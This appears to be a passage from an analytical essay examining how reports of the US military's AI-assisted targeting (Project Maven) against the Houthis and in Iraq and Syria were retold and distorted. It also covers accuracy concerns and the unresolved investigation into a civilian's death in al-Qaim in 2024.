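The technology site Engadget changed the statement more. In its version, reposted as Kowatek's *The Pentagon used Project Maven-developed AI to identify air strike targets*, the Pentagon used AI to find launchers and "surface combatants", "which it had then destroyed" in air strikes. A surface combatant is a warship, such as a destroyer or a frigate, so the term doesn't cover a skiff packed with explosives. It also doesn't cover smugglers' boats, which Moore may have meant. More importantly, Engadget dropped the words "several of which". Without them, US forces seem to have destroyed everything the software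 found, and because the software found it. Neither Moore nor Central Command is on record as saying that.

According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *US Military Used 'Computer Vision' To Help Pinpoint Targets To Strike*, the algorithms helped to find Houthi launchers in Yemen "and in vessels in the Red Sea". The "in" before "vessels" means that the launchers were aboard the vessels, not that the algorithms helped to find the vessels themselves. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the vessels in Central Command's notices from that month were uncrewed boats, not ships carrying rockets.

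Three days after the interview article, Bloomberg itself published a stronger version of the statement. In the opening of her feature, which appears in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*, Manson wrote that, according to Moore, computer vision algorithms "have located" the launchers and vessels. This differs only slightly from helping to identify them, because a detection comes with a location, though "have located" sounds more complete. Manson had also interviewed Moore, so she was better placed than other writers to choose the verb.

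The feature dates the finds to "the past several weeks", or roughly January and February 2024, when US forces were already bombing Yemen. It also says that computer vision found the vessels, whereas the first article mentioned only "AI systems". Unless Manson was just condensing, this is the best published evidence that Moore meant computer vision at sea as well as on land. The feature's opening is also more careful than the first article, since it mentions strikes only in connection with Iraq and Syria.

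By 2026 most accounts no longer mentioned Moore. The Brennan Center, a New York law and policy institute, lists Yemen among the places where the US had used the Maven Smart System. *Point, click, destroy*, the Economist's review of Manson's book, says the system "has spotted" rocket launchers there. Both name Palantir's platform, whereas Moore was talking about the algorithms. The Brennan Center's sentence is probably still true, because Central Command did use the platform. "Spotted" is harder to defend, since it leaves out the people who had to decide what the software had detected. Manson interviewed scores of people for the book and may have had other sources on Yemen, but the review doesn't mention any.

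In an NPR interview with Manson, published by Texas Public Radio as *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), the host said AI was used "in strikes against" the Houthis in 2024, and Manson didn't object. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ mentioned only Iraq and Syria when it described Maven's part in the 2024 air strikes. Because it left out Yemen, RTÉ's account was the closest to what Moore reportedly said about strikes.

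### The argument over speed and accuracy

Bloomberg News called Moore's comments the "strongest known confirmation" that the US military was using computer vision to identify targets it later hit. This seems fair for Iraq and Syria, where she reportedly tied the algorithms to one night's strikes, but it is less convincing for Yemen. Bloomberg was also judging what officials had admitted, and the practice itself was older.

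*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation that draws on Manson's book, dates Maven's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. It also describes a case from the 2019 American raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, said he and his two friends were farm laborers driving home from an olive press. Both friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

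Moore defended the software by saying that it only narrows the search and that people do the rest. An incident described in *Point, click, destroy* supports using it this way. Just before a planned drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When Maven's operators later ran it on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. A commander with that software would have had more time to call off the strike.

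In the al-Baghdadi raid, the software was just as good at detecting what people had missed. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was about who was in the vehicle, and detecting a vehicle doesn't identify the people inside.

Critics therefore worry about what people do after a detection and how quickly they do it. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) quotes Elke Schwarz, a specialist in warfare technology, as saying that with systems this fast and large "human judgement somewhat falls behind". She also thinks people tend not to question what a computer produces. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, fears that commanders who rely on such systems will get worse at judging targets themselves. Both were speaking in 2026 about AI-assisted targeting in general, but their concerns apply to what Moore described in 2024.

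Moore would have agreed with part of this. "The benefit that you get from algorithms is speed," she told Bloomberg, as quoted by Airwars. The disagreement is about how the saved time is used. Civilians should be safer than before if analysts spend it studying each target for longer, but may not be if they spend it getting through more targets. Central Command hasn't said how long its staff spent on a target in Yemen, so outsiders can't tell which happened there.

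Accuracy is the other worry. The usual evidence is the 60% rate for tanks in Manson's feature, but *Point, click, destroy* reports the more alarming figure that Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometer long after the US began using it to help Ukraine. That rate would produce 1,440 incorrect detections in an image covering 12 by 12 kilometers. The emptier parts of Yemen should produce fewer, but people would still have a lot of false alarms to sort through.

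The accuracy figures have also changed in the retelling. Airwars writes that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts like western Iraq, where the weather can suddenly change the landscape. But a newsletter's summary of Manson's reporting said the models struggled everywhere except in deserts. The two accounts lead to opposite conclusions about how well Maven would work in Yemen.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

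On March 10, 2026, Airwars and The Independent published what seems to be the only attempt to check Moore's account against a particular strike. The strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. According to The Independent, he heard a volley of noise on the night of February 2, 2024, and stepped outside, where a US missile hit a parked car next to him. His family took two days to collect his remains, which his brother Anmar, a nurse, had to identify. The strikes on the town also reportedly killed three to five medical workers from the Popular Mobilization Forces, a group of Iranian-backed militias partly integrated into the Iraqi state.

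In a late 2024 report, the US military found it "more likely than not" that the strike had caused two civilian deaths. In July 2025, the Defense Department confirmed one, an adult man. By then the family had received a two-line letter of condolence, dated January 29, 2025 and signed by an Air Force general, with no account of how al-Rawi died. Anmar said the family got no compensation from the United States.

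Moore had said that algorithms helped to narrow down the targets for that night's strikes, so the journalists asked whether AI was behind the error. A Central Command spokesperson for Operation Inherent Resolve, the US-led mission against Islamic State, told Airwars that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said that Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

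Airwars calls this an apparent contradiction, but the two answers may be compatible. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found that they examine whether civilians were hurt, not what technology helped to select the target. If the investigation of al-Rawi's death was like the others, "no indication" may only mean that nobody checked whether AI was used. The first answer sounds like a denial, but it would then be little evidence that AI was not used.

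The second answer doesn't quite address the question either. Moore reportedly said that algorithms had helped to narrow down targets for the strikes as a group, which could be true even if the software had no part in choosing some of them. To settle the question, somebody would have to confirm that the strike on the car was among the 85 and then trace how that target got onto the list.

Dorsey concluded that the US military isn't keeping a record of its targeting assessments and can't trace the intelligence behind a target. She also argued that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). That standard seems right, because without a record of AI use the military can't learn whether the software contributes to mistakes.

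A record may still exist. Central Command's software for approving targets logged who changed what, and a spokesperson may not have had access to the files, or permission to describe them. Shabibi writes that the number of strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified, which suggests that secrecy may be as much of an obstacle as poor record-keeping. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products by 2025. Future cases may be easier to trace if that disclosure stays attached when the information moves into a target file.

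Some accounts overstate what the investigation found. The British magazine Prospect wrote that Airwars had "confirmed" that the strike used AI targeting, but Airwars put a question mark in its headline. The evidence is circumstantial. Apart from Moore's statement, the main clue is Airwars's report that the 18th Airborne Corps was responsible for the strikes that night. In a 2020 exercise, the corps's soldiers were the first in the US Army to hit a target that an AI program had found. AI probably helped somewhere in the operation, but nobody has shown that it identified this car as a target.

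Even if it did, that wouldn't explain why al-Rawi died. He was a bystander, and an algorithm can identify a car correctly while everyone fails to notice the man beside it. The mistake might have been in the estimate of who else was nearby. Central Command told The Independent that it found no errors in that estimate or in the analysts' vetting, so its account doesn't explain his death.

### What the answers mean for Yemen

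The journalists who asked about al-Qaim couldn't find out whether AI had been involved, even though they had a date, a place, a victim's name, an official letter and a statement by Moore about that night. Moore named no strike in Yemen. If someone asked Central Command about a particular one, such as its February 8 attack on four boats, it would probably give a similar answer.

This comparison is limited because the spokesperson represented the mission in Iraq and Syria, and the staff who handled strikes on Yemen may have kept better records. Targets in Yemen were also often missiles that US forces said were about to launch. The history of such a target may cover only minutes, which could make it easier to reconstruct, or could mean that nobody had time to write much down.

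Central Command's answers also do not count against Moore's claim. She could have known from the analysts that the algorithms were finding launchers, even if the command never recorded which strikes followed. Her claim would then be true in general but impossible to check in any given case.

### Later reports of AI targeting against the Houthis

The heaviest American bombing of Yemen was Operation Rough Rider, from March to May 2025, a year after Moore's interview. No official seems to have said publicly how AI was used in it. Central Command very probably used Maven, since Cooper had said two months earlier that his command used it daily. Moore had also told Bloomberg in a later interview that Maven was "exceptionally critical to our function", according to The Independent.

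This campaign is a better test of Schwarz's worry than the strikes of early 2024. ACLED's count averages about nine airstrike events a day during Rough Rider, up from fewer than one a day before. If pressure to get through targets ever weakened the human checks in Yemen, it was more likely to have done so then. But there is no public evidence of how long those checks took or how many of the targets an algorithm had found.

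Central Command continued to describe AI's role much as Moore had. During the 2026 war with Iran, its spokesperson told Manson that it was using AI tools to generate "points of interest", a term Manson explained to Texas Public Radio as covering everything before a decision to target. Moore had made the same distinction between finding a possible target and deciding to attack it. But Manson added that the Maven Smart System could by then help choose weapons and the order of strikes. Moore had said that in late 2023 a recommendation engine fell short of people at both tasks.

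By the summer of 2026 the Houthis were at war with Saudi Arabia again. Saudi aircraft bombed Sana'a airport on July 13, and the Houthis declared a blockade of Saudi shipping, according to DeCamp's *US Ramps Up Intelligence, Targeting Support for Saudi Arabia’s War* (2026), on the news site Antiwar.com. On September 10, CNN reported that more than 100 US military personnel were in Saudi Arabia, helping its forces select Houthi targets. They had helped the Saudis use a targeting tool that shows officers the battlefield in real time, but they took no direct part in strikes, according to Ynet's *More than 100 US military personnel operating in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

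Five days later a US official confirmed that Central Command had a task force for "enhancing intelligence sharing and planning support" with the Saudis, according to The Straits Times' *US task force aiding Saudis with intel, planning support* (2026). That description doesn't mention AI. The link to AI comes from officials who compared the tool to the Maven Smart System, according to *AI Is Reshaping the Yemen Battlefield*, an analysis by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states.

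The comparison does not show whether the tool contains algorithms that find launchers, because officers could use a live map of the battlefield even if people had put every object on it. In late October, One News Page's *US Aids Saudi AI Targeting Against Yemen Houthis* (2026) described the American help simply as "AI-assisted targeting" and reported that experts doubted AI would be decisive. This wording may reflect new information, or it may have become more definite as it was repeated, as Moore's sentence did.

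If the tool does find targets, Moore's assurances about human checks don't cover it, because she was talking about American operators and the Saudis make their own strike decisions. DeCamp reports that a recent Saudi air strike hit a prison in the northern province of al-Jawf and killed at least 23 people, including a child. Nothing published connects the tool with that strike. To rule out a connection, an investigator would need records from two governments, and in al-Rawi's case it was hard to get them from one.
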